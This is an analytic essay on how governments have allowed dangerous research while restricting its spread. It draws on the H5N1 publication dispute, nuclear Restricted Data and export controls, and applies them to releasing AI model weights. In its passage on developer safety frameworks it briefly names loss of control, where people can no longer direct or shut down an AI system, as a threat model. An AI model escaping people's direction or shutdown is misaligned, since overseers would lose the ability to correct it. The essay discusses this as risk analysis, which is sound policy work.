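# Permitting Dangerous Research While Restricting Its Spread: Precedents from Virology, Nuclear Secrecy and Export Control, and Their Fit to AI Model Weights

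## Doing dangerous research and sharing it: the distinction and the default rule

Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose whose results could also help someone do serious harm. For example, a virologist might alter a bird-flu virus to learn which wild strains to monitor. A company might train an AI model that is good at finding security holes in software, which helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. In each case, something dangerous now exists at one site, and a government has to decide whether to control making it, telling others how to make it, or handing it over.

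Governments have seldom wanted to ban dangerous research outright, because the same fields produce vaccines, power stations and safer software. Since the 1940s the United States in particular has tried several times to allow the work while limiting who gets the results. This approach depends on distinguishing conduct from dissemination. Conduct means doing the research or building the thing, whether or not anyone outside learns of it. Dissemination means passing results, methods, materials or files to people outside the group that made them. The distinction is hard to maintain because people who build remarkable things usually want to tell others, and people who hear about dangerous work often want it stopped.

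### Four places to put the control

1. The work itself. A government can forbid an experiment, refuse to pay for it, or make it wait for a review. US policy on gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, and in the disputed cases make a pathogen more dangerous) is the main example.
2. Publication. The work goes ahead, and the government tries to stop or trim the public account of it, as US advisers did in 2011 when they asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on H5N1 bird flu.
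3. Transfer to chosen recipients. Results may travel, but only to people the government accepts. Export controls sort recipients mainly by country and nationality. Nuclear secrecy sorts them by security clearance, under a legal category called Restricted Data.
4. Materials. The government guards a scarce physical input, a chokepoint, and worries less about who knows what. Nuclear weapons are again the model case, because a bomb design is only a drawing to someone without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

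These controls take effect at different times. A ban on an experiment acts before there is anything to leak. A control on publication has one chance to work, usually late, when a manuscript exists and several people have read it. Control of materials can keep working after the paper is public. The nuclear regime appears twice in the list because it restricts both information and materials, which makes it a tricky precedent. If few countries have the bomb, it is hard to tell whether that is due to secrecy or to the difficulty of getting plutonium.

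Sharing also comes in degrees, so at least in principle there are options between publishing everything and suppressing it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, broke a release decision into content (what goes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They pointed out that AI researchers already made such choices for commercial or practical reasons, and often published without the data and code needed for a straightforward replication. They also set out why people disagree about holding work back. Sceptics think another group will soon build and release the same thing, while supporters answer that even a delay helps if defenders use the time. Restriction also risks leaving a few rich groups and nations in charge of the technology.

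Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested, among other things, moving the risk review to the start of a project, so that less depends on decisions made at publication. That would shift the control from sharing research to doing it. They acknowledged that this is difficult because much AI research builds very general capabilities, and nobody can say at the start what people will use them for.

### Model weights, and two ways of releasing a model

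Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They make up the model and are stored in a file. Muse Glimmer, a small model from Meta, has 30 billion of them. SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) that a model of this size would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers had reduced this to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card. Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the weights. Developers can also modify it and run it on their own hardware, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026).

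The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers send in requests and get back answers. The developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* relies on this last option when it rates misuse of hosted models in biology and cybersecurity as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably come first, someone will notice, and the company can then "undeploy" the model. That order of events is a guess, and it would not hold for a fast or quiet attacker. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because even if Meta takes down its download page, the copies people have already made keep working.

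Model weights fit awkwardly into the list of four. Readers of a paper about a virus learn how to make something, but they still need a laboratory, the skill and the materials. A weights file is already the finished product, so publishing it is both telling and handing over, and the recipient then needs only enough computing power to run it.

In an essay released with Muse Glimmer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave two reasons for releasing open models, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026). He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models are needed to compete with Chinese ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya had listed the first concern, about concentrated power, seven years earlier. The argument is serious, and it also suits Meta, whose rivals sell hosted access.

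Even Meta treats building a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions. The Next Web reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when the company launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it had not decided whether to release the weights, though it still planned to release those of version 1.2.

Some developers have written this distinction into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, is similar. A "high" rating delays deployment until safeguards are in place, and a "critical" rating can delay further development. The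 framework treats open release as one kind of deployment, and it lists a move from closed to open as an example of a change that requires an updated risk report.

Two thresholds make sense because the harms arise in different ways. Meta expects catastrophes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to come mostly from hostile people using a deployed model, so controlling release prevents most of them. It thinks loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a system, is about as likely with a model that never leaves the company as with one that is released. There is also a practical reason for two thresholds. In the worst cases, Meta writes, the necessary limits on access to the weights would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a team cannot keep improving a model that hardly any of its members can access.

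The upper threshold has already affected development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. One of the two reasons was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. But companies write these rules themselves and can change them. An earlier version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk. The current version replaces that commitment with a condition, that Meta will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down, though the two may have the same effect in practice.

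### The default rule: classified or unrestricted

The US government has had a general policy on sharing the research it funds since September 21, 1985, when the Reagan White House issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials at the time feared that the Soviet bloc was building weapons with American technology.

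It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose findings "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results companies or governments ordinarily keep to themselves. The test is what scientists in a field normally do with their findings, regardless of how dangerous the work is, so a study of a lethal pathogen and a study of beetles can both qualify.

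The default rule is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, agencies must use classification. An agency must consider whether to classify the research before awarding the money, and must periodically review its grants and contracts afterwards. It may not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of research it has not classified, except as federal statutes provide.

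The default rule leaves researchers free both to conduct unclassified research and to report it. Under the rule, officials can permit the work but hold back the results only by classifying the research, which allows the work to continue among people with clearances.

The rule rested on evidence as much as on principle. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied how technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found a significant flow through many routes, with universities and open scientific communication a minor one. But the panel was considering a rival state trying to catch up in general technology, which limits how far its conclusion applies to the precedents that follow. A low average rate of leakage is little evidence about the danger of a single finding that a small group could turn into a weapon.

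An official who finds an unclassified result that looks too dangerous to publish can classify it or ask the scientists to withhold it voluntarily. Classifying it late takes it away from students, foreign colleagues and anyone else without a clearance, some of whom may have produced it. Withholding it voluntarily can bring the research under export controls. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), the university's guidance to its staff, warns that research with restrictions on dissemination or on access by foreign nationals no longer counts as fundamental for export-control purposes. Stanford attributes this to NSDD-189, whose text contains no such sentence. The condition is in the export regulations, which exclude fundamental research from control only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Fundamental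 Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). So a scientist who agrees to keep a method quiet may need a licence to explain it to a foreign student in the same lab, depending on the technology and the student's nationality.

This leaves only a little legal room for research that is unclassified but withheld. The government has a middle category, controlled unclassified information, with its own safeguarding and cybersecurity requirements, as COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025) explains to universities. In 2022 Congress directed the National Science Foundation, through *42 U.S.C. § 19038*, to plan how to identify the research areas it supports that might involve such information. But that provision concerns researchers' access to information that is already controlled, and it gives the Foundation no general power to put an ordinary finding in the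 category because it turned out to be alarming.

The exception for statutes is the bigger gap in the default rule. Exceptions have been used most in biology, so the rule was already weakening in the field where a single paper might do the most harm. *Federal Research Security Policies* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that controls in biology extend to fundamental research itself, through a mixture of law, federal guidance and self-governance. Guidance is not a statute, so part of this oversight is hard to reconcile with the directive, unless a condition on a grant does not count as a restriction.

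The directive has little bearing on AI models from private companies. A firm that trains a model with its own money is not doing federally funded work or, in most cases, fundamental research as the directive defines it, so the rule does not protect the firm. A university group that trained a model with a federal grant, and meant to publish the weights as its field ordinarily does, would have a much better claim. The same file could therefore be covered by the rule or not, depending on who paid for it and what they intended to do with it, which seems an odd basis for deciding how dangerous it is to share.

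The rule still applies to universities, though it is under some strain. The Congressional Research Service finds that its principles largely govern federal research policy today. It also reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2024 that those principles remained valid even though much had changed since 1985, including China's rise as a competitor and the military importance of civilian technology. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, uses NSDD-189 to define fundamental research in its current instructions for reviewing grant proposals.

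Officials now control whom researchers work with. The same Department of War instructions bar funding for fundamental research in collaboration with any organisation on 13 government lists. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) called for a ban on fundamental research funding to high-risk entities and for automated vetting of proposals, while maintaining that American research "remains open". Mayer Brown describes a proposal, which Congress did not enact, to make universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers even after they left. These measures restrict who does the work and with whom, but mostly don't restrict the sharing of results. An engineer at a blacklisted institute in China can't join the project but can read the published paper. That makes sense if the worry is about training, know-how and early access, but it doesn't address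 results that are dangerous once published.

### When a line counts as stable

A line between doing dangerous research and sharing it is stable if, under pressure, the results stay restricted and the work stays permitted. The restriction fails when someone leaks the results, steals them or finds them independently. Restrictions can also extend to the research itself, as when a government stops funding experiments because it no longer believes it can contain the results.

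It is easy to keep dangerous results from spreading, or to let the research continue, if a policy has to do only one. A total ban on the research keeps its results from spreading, at least from the laboratories that obey it, and a policy of publishing everything lets the research continue. NSDD-189 has done well at keeping research going for four decades, largely because it requires so little to limit the spread of results. Outside classification, it restricts hardly anything that could then escape.

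"Stay restricted" also needs a stated duration. If defenders need six months to patch software or stock a vaccine, keeping the secret for a year is enough. Keeping it for as long as the weapon would work is much harder. A restriction that nobody has tried to get around also proves little, because the result may have stayed secret either because the controls were good or because no one capable of using it went looking.

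## Publish, redact or withhold: the H5N1 dispute of 2011–2012

In the autumn of 2011, two teams of virologists wanted to publish experiments showing that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. The US government, which had paid for the work, asked the scientists and two journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. It did not try to undo the work itself. Few other cases test so directly whether a government can control publication while leaving the research alone. The attempt ended a little over four months later, when the advisers who had proposed it voted to allow the methods to be published.

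H5N1 has infected people since 1997, nearly always through contact with sick poultry. In April 2012, Anthony Fauci, who headed the branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funded both teams, told senators that about 600 people had had confirmed infections since 2003 and that nearly 60% of them had died (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). The true death rate may be lower, since mild cases seldom reach a hospital, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how flu researchers were still arguing about it. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it rarely spread from person to person. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily that way, and the two teams set out to learn whether it could.

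### The experiments and who paid for them

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. It did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Fouchier's virus was much closer to wild H5N1 and worried people more.

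Fouchier's descriptions added to the worry. At a conference in Malta in September 2011, he called the result "very bad news, indeed" and said the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. By February 2012 he was saying that it did not spread that efficiently, and that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had become severely ill. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, asked him about the discrepancy and got no reply. In the months between, hardly anyone in the public debate had read the papers, and ABC News reported that the virus had killed all 40 animals exposed to it.

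The US government had asked for this research. In 2006 NIH convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research, and the panel called for experiments on how the virus might start spreading between people. NIH then commissioned several, including these two. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that the group paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

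### Publishing the warning without the method

The manuscripts reached the government's advisers late and indirectly. According to Ehrlich (2014) in *H5N1*, someone showed them to the White House National Security Staff, who passed their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and public health experts that included Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge. The board mostly wrote guidelines, but it had reviewed a few papers before, including two in 2005 on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, and had recommended publishing those in full.

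Couriers delivered the H5N1 manuscripts to eight board members on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other members soon joined the review, and after hundreds of e-mails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, the board agreed on 21 November to recommend withholding material, which it had never done before. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the board's acting chair, a microbiologist, told senators that members unanimously opposed full publication but were split over redaction, which suggests that some wanted even less in print.

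HHS accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December, in a statement that appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). HHS recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and said the government was "working to establish a mechanism" for giving those details to people with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding, because the board had no legal authority over the papers, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, and HHS had none over the journals. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to redact if the government produced the mechanism.

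Board members set out their reasons in *Science* in January 2012. They wanted every government to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain until then. But they thought that publishing the method would mostly help people equipped to repeat the work, who might include "some person, organization, or government" that meant harm. They judged that the potential harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits of publishing everything. Keim told a reporter, "I can't think of another pathogenic organism that is as scary as this one." Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction as a slippery slope, then decided that the work was too easy to repeat for it to be "a good idea to put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, repeatedly stressed that publication is irreversible,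 saying, "You can't unring a bell." The board also worried that a published method would draw more laboratories into the field and make accidents more likely.

Virologists objected at once. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University said the advice set a precedent for censoring results whose wide circulation "would benefit, not harm, humanity" (Ingham and Hautefeuille, 2011, *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row*). John Oxford, a London virologist, expected the same virus to arise naturally sooner or later among the world's billions of poultry. Fouchier redrafted his paper as the board had asked, but he argued that the full findings could save lives by showing how the virus becomes airborne. He also denied that they were a blueprint for terrorists, saying that recreating the virus would take a very large, highly skilled team and specialised facilities. Kawaoka stressed that the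 data were valuable for monitoring wild strains and preparing vaccines, and thought that "the results should be shared".

Fouchier and Casadevall disagreed about how hard the experiments were, and how useful redaction is depends on who was right. Redaction protects against people who could carry out a method if they read it but could not work it out for themselves. There are many such people if the work takes less skill, as Casadevall thought, but few if it takes as much as Fouchier said, because a team that skilled would need little help from a paper.

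### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

The board had also discussed a moratorium on communicating results of this kind until scientists and governments agreed on how to handle them. On 20 January 2012, two months after the board advised restricting what scientists could share, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause the research itself for 60 days. They would do no experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and none with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies agreed to abide by the pause. It lasted a year, and according to Epstein the researchers resumed on the grounds that some countries had by then met the conditions for safe work.

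Meanwhile, the World Health Organization (WHO) had brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They agreed that the details would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild strains, and might help with vaccines. Some pointed out that the methods were not novel, so knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted details. The group reached a consensus that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given the urgent public health need for the data. It favoured full publication, after a delay to review laboratory safety and explain the research to the public.

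The conclusion was firm, but it came from a rather narrow group. Although the participants understood the papers better than almost anyone, most came from the field whose work was in question. They also did not end the deadlock. David Fidler, an expert in international law at Indiana University, told Butler that Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

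Redaction could work only if the missing details still reached the people who would use them against a pandemic. By February the authors had prepared redacted drafts and the journals had given conditional consent, but nobody had a way to distribute the withheld details. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had "led us to understand" that a way would exist. When the board met again in March, officials told members that "legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing the details with some people and not others, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).

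The effort to arrange selective access does not seem to have got far. In Geneva, people were still asking who would qualify, which organisation would decide, and how to send the material securely. The nearest thing to selective access was at the March meeting, where foreign experts received paper copies and had to hand them back. Supervised reading can work for a few people in a room, but it would be of little use to a laboratory that wanted to check new poultry-market samples against the findings.

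Export controls were one obstacle. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exclusion for fundamental research when they agreed to redact their papers, which then fell under the export rules of both the United States and the Netherlands. The foreign experts could read the manuscripts in March only because both governments had issued special licences.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries also posed a problem, presumably because a health ministry that received the details might have to release them to anyone who asked. Redaction could also undermine an international agreement. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share flu samples and in return share in the benefits of research on them. Officials in Indonesia and other countries with the disease saw redaction as withholding,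 and the Congressional Research Service noted that such countries might become less willing to supply virus samples as a result. Classifying the papers, as NSDD-189 allows, would have made this worse by shutting out the foreign laboratories that most needed the details.

Some of these obstacles were easier to overcome than others. The licences for the March meeting show that export law slowed sharing but did not forbid it, and Collins objected that nobody could set up a system quickly. A standing arrangement, with recipients vetted and licences agreed before a dangerous paper appeared, might have dealt with both problems. Freedom-of-information laws and the virus-sharing agreement are harder to work around because they depend on other governments.

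Although the board gave up on restricting access to these papers, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) urged the government to soon build a mechanism for doing so, because the board expected further results that only certain researchers and health officials should see. *Nature*'s editors, by contrast, decided that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting access to chosen readers.

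AI model weights are harder to redact than a flu paper. An editor can publish the paper's warning, which takes a sentence, and withhold the pages that describe the method, but nobody can usefully publish half a weights file. However, AI companies that offer hosted access already have a channel for controlled sharing, which the biologists lacked.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board reconvened at NIH on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the revised manuscripts for two hours, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts and intelligence officials. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications. The government accepted both recommendations in April. Collins (2012) said in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D.,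 Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information "must be shared" with those who could use it to prepare for a pandemic. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year, after a further delay over a Dutch export licence. Both papers made their methods public while the researchers' own moratorium on such experiments was still in force.

NSABB's (2012) public statement attributed the change to additional information that had altered its assessment of risk and benefit. The main clarification about risk was that Fouchier's virus "was not highly lethal" when ferrets caught it through the air, as Patterson (2012) summarised it for university administrators in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. The majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and so neither would enable misuse in the near term. It added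 that Fouchier's paper should leave out any information that would allow someone to make such a virus. On benefit, members had seen unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field, which suggested that knowing about specific mutations could improve surveillance.

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus was as dangerous as its wild parent and that his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because the mutations that arise in a laboratory may not be the ones that arise in nature, and surveillance was too poor to catch a newly transmissible virus before it spread.

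It is doubtful that much of the information about risk was new. Fauci told Cohen that the revisions were "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about making the old data clear. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saw no new data that made the virus look milder. After Fouchier explained himself at a public meeting in late February, *Science* contacted seven board members, and all seven said their first impression was that his explanation had not changed their views.

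In their January article, board members wrote that the scientists had kept the virus highly pathogenic "in one instance", so they apparently knew that Kawaoka's hybrid was mild when they advised redacting his paper. Learning that it was mild can therefore hardly explain why they voted unanimously, two months after the article, to publish the paper in full. The field data may explain part of the change, and so may a classified briefing. Keim testified that the briefing left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences.

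But the biggest change was that officials had effectively ruled out redaction, so members could only recommend publishing everything or nothing. Keim and several colleagues told *Nature* afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so at least some members voted for publication as a second choice.

The missing mechanism cannot fully explain the board's votes, because it was missing for both papers and only Fouchier's divided the board. Once members had to choose between publishing each paper in full or not at all, they had to decide how dangerous each one was, and the clarifications probably persuaded some of the twelve who voted to publish Fouchier's. Keim said that even those twelve were uneasy. The Congressional Research Service observed that the board never stated how much weight it gave to each reason.

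### Osterholm's letter

Osterholm had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials had been more concerned with getting the government out of a difficult position than with carefully analysing risk and benefit. The letter leaked within a day.

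CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, reported his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did that kind of research themselves, and that nobody who worked on front-line surveillance was there to test the claim that surveillance teams would use the data. He called the security briefing "useless", partly because it ignored the risk of irresponsible scientists repeating the work in unsafe laboratories. He also said Fouchier had told the meeting about a further finding, not in the manuscript, which would raise the same dispute again with the next paper. Ehrlich, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm's letter made "very valid points". Relman thought the process unbalanced and said he had not had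 time to assess some of the data, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

Patterson answered on 25 April that "there was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", as quoted in 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes her response to each charge. She said her staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that an official from the US Department of Agriculture and an assistant director-general of WHO had represented surveillance and control. The board's members, she said, were themselves experts chosen by the government for their impartiality, and many had told her that the briefing was thorough and helpful. She added that Osterholm had not suggested any other experts for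 NIH to invite, but he had written in his letter that he had recommended several, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

Patterson dealt better with the details than with the underlying arrangement, in which NIH had funded the research, managed the board and funded the work of many of its members, while NIH staff drew up the agenda. Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, was asked whether members might have feared offending the agency. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he answered, though he said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

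The board learned that redaction was impossible from the same government that had promised to make it work. None of this shows that anyone rigged the meeting, but the government's advice probably affected the votes more than any speaker did, and it deserved a second opinion. Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda, and give the agency that had funded a piece of research only a limited part in discussing it.

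### Asking the question earlier

Board members on both sides of the vote agreed that they had been consulted far too late, "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute", as Relman put it. The board could only decide how much more information would get out, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and many flu researchers had seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University. Ebright saw little point in restricting the papers by then.

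The government had years of warning. In 2004 a National Research Council report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and by Keim's count the H5N1 work matched at least two of them. In 2007 the board recommended that scientists and institutions identify such projects at the start, and that the government develop ways of communicating sensitive results. The recommendations had little effect because scientists resisted burdensome new procedures. NIH had commissioned the two studies but did not know the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

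Afterwards Keim asked senators for a policy that would follow the riskiest research "from cradle to grave" and leave the rest alone. Ehrlich thought someone should have considered the danger when the teams designed the experiments, and should have planned how to communicate the results before there were any. In its March findings, the NSABB called for a detailed analysis of risks and benefits before anyone conducted or published experiments that change how an animal virus spreads or which species it infects. During the same meeting, the government issued a new oversight policy, which a later section discusses. Keim complained that the policy did not require review by anyone without a stake in the work.

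An early review gives a government more options. It can change the experiment, decline to fund it, or settle in advance who will see the results and obtain the licences. But nobody yet knows what the scientists will find. Fouchier and Kawaoka might have found that H5N1 could not adapt to mammals, which would have been reassuring and probably harmless to publish. An early reviewer has to judge an experiment by the worst result it might plausibly give, and so may stop work that would have turned out to be safe.

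## Working in secret: nuclear Restricted Data and cleared private firms

A closed community of cleared people has carried out American nuclear research since the Second World War, much of it inside private companies. Everyone involved has already agreed not to talk about the work, so officials can let an experiment go ahead without guessing what it will find, then decide what to release once they know the results. Such a community also provides a standing group of vetted people who may read the details, which the H5N1 advisers asked for and never got.

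Physicists began withholding nuclear research before the government showed any interest in secrecy. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, started asking colleagues in February 1939 to hold back fission results that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempts failed, but by June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, and journals were to print them later with their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made errors in similar measurements and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Nobody can prove that the American figure would have changed the German programme, but this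 is about as good an example as exists of secrecy that hindered an enemy and not the people who kept the secret.

Secrecy need not make research slow, either. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and some bombs. Waters (2003) recounts in *The American Gas Centrifuge* how two government contractors, Union Carbide and Garrett, raised the output of a single machine a hundredfold in less than ten years from 1960. The programme also had a public by-product, a centrifuge that purified flu vaccine well enough to give to young children and people over 60. Waters had reason to praise the technology, as chief scientist at USEC, a company that was reviving it, but the contractors clearly made a great deal of progress without publishing their designs.

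### What makes data restricted

Congress first tried to separate the science from the technology. Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill of December 1945 would have left basic scientific information free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". One witness warned that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". While the committee was working on the bill, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and the committee dropped the distinction.

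The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a single category, Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to produce power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added weapon design to the definition but otherwise changed it little. It also made release easier by letting the Commission declassify data whose publication posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required it to find no adverse effect at all. The 1954 Act encouraged wider access for industry because companies wanted to build power reactors.

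Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders. Unlike Restricted Data, the information it covers starts out free and becomes secret only when an authorized official classifies it. The government must also own, produce or control the information. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes the order then in force, under which officials could not classify private research that drew on no classified information until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it.

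Information can be Restricted Data without an official decision to classify it or a government interest in it. Anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether in a weapons laboratory or at home. This doctrine is called "born secret" or "born classified". In principle, officials only recognise that information belongs in the category or remove it.

On paper, this law separates doing research from sharing it more cleanly than any other in this history. Quist notes that the Act does not forbid anyone from generating Restricted Data, only from communicating it to unauthorised people. This can have the absurd result that a person produces Restricted Data but has no right to possess it, because they lack a security clearance. The freedom to think about bombs was also of limited practical use in 1946, because the same Act gave the government a monopoly on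 fissionable material.

### How a private firm does classified work

Most companies that handle classified U.S. information follow the industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, which the Defense Department issued in 2020. A firm goes through roughly these steps.

1. A government agency, or a company that already has clearance, sponsors the firm because it needs the firm to see classified information. The firm cannot apply on its own behalf.
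2. The government decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which is a judgement about the whole company. The firm must exist under US law and have a record of integrity. The people in certain top posts, including the senior manager and the security officer, must hold clearances themselves.
3. The firm declares its foreign owners, lenders, directors and income. If a foreign interest could influence it, the government can demand protections. These range from a board resolution that keeps the foreign owner away from classified matters to an arrangement in which cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares.
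4. Each employee who needs access undergoes a background investigation and signs a nondisclosure agreement. Apart from rare and limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify.
5. A cleared employee still sees only what the job requires. Whoever holds the information has to decide that a colleague needs to know it.
6. Government inspectors review the firm's security, and the firm inspects itself and reports losses and suspicious contacts. It can lose its clearance if it falls short.
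7. Before the firm publishes anything about a classified contract, including unclassified information, it must obtain the government's approval.

Nearly all of these rules govern who may have access to information. They don't specify which questions a firm investigates, and a cleared company can run an ordinary business alongside its secret work. But the need for a sponsor also gives officials some control over what research is done. A firm that wants to do secret research for its own purposes, with no government customer, can't meet this first requirement.

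In April 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission opened another route for nuclear work by issuing permits for access to Restricted Data. Its successor, the Energy Department, later took over the permits. An applicant has to show a possible use for the data in its "business, trade or profession" and accept the security rules. Its employees also need clearances, and the Commission created a lighter one, called L, for those who needed only less sensitive material. A company could therefore use secret information to develop and sell a commercial reactor without working for the government.

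### The private centrifuge projects

The permit system faced a harder test in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, because a centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) presents studies in which the Commission warned that building a secret plant would not be too difficult. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* records that the United States and its allies agreed in 1960 to put the technology under secrecy controls.

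But the Commission could hardly turn the companies away. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and American policy was to win the world market for nuclear technology. The Commission's staff at first offered companies access to the government's centrifuge data, according to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, for the House Committee on Government Operations. In return, a company would follow the security rules, share its technical results and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff noted that these terms would not cover a company that didn't want the government's data.

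That gap soon worried them. The final rule, which took effect in April 1961, applied to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The Commission was now claiming control over privately funded discoveries, although it avoided saying so plainly.

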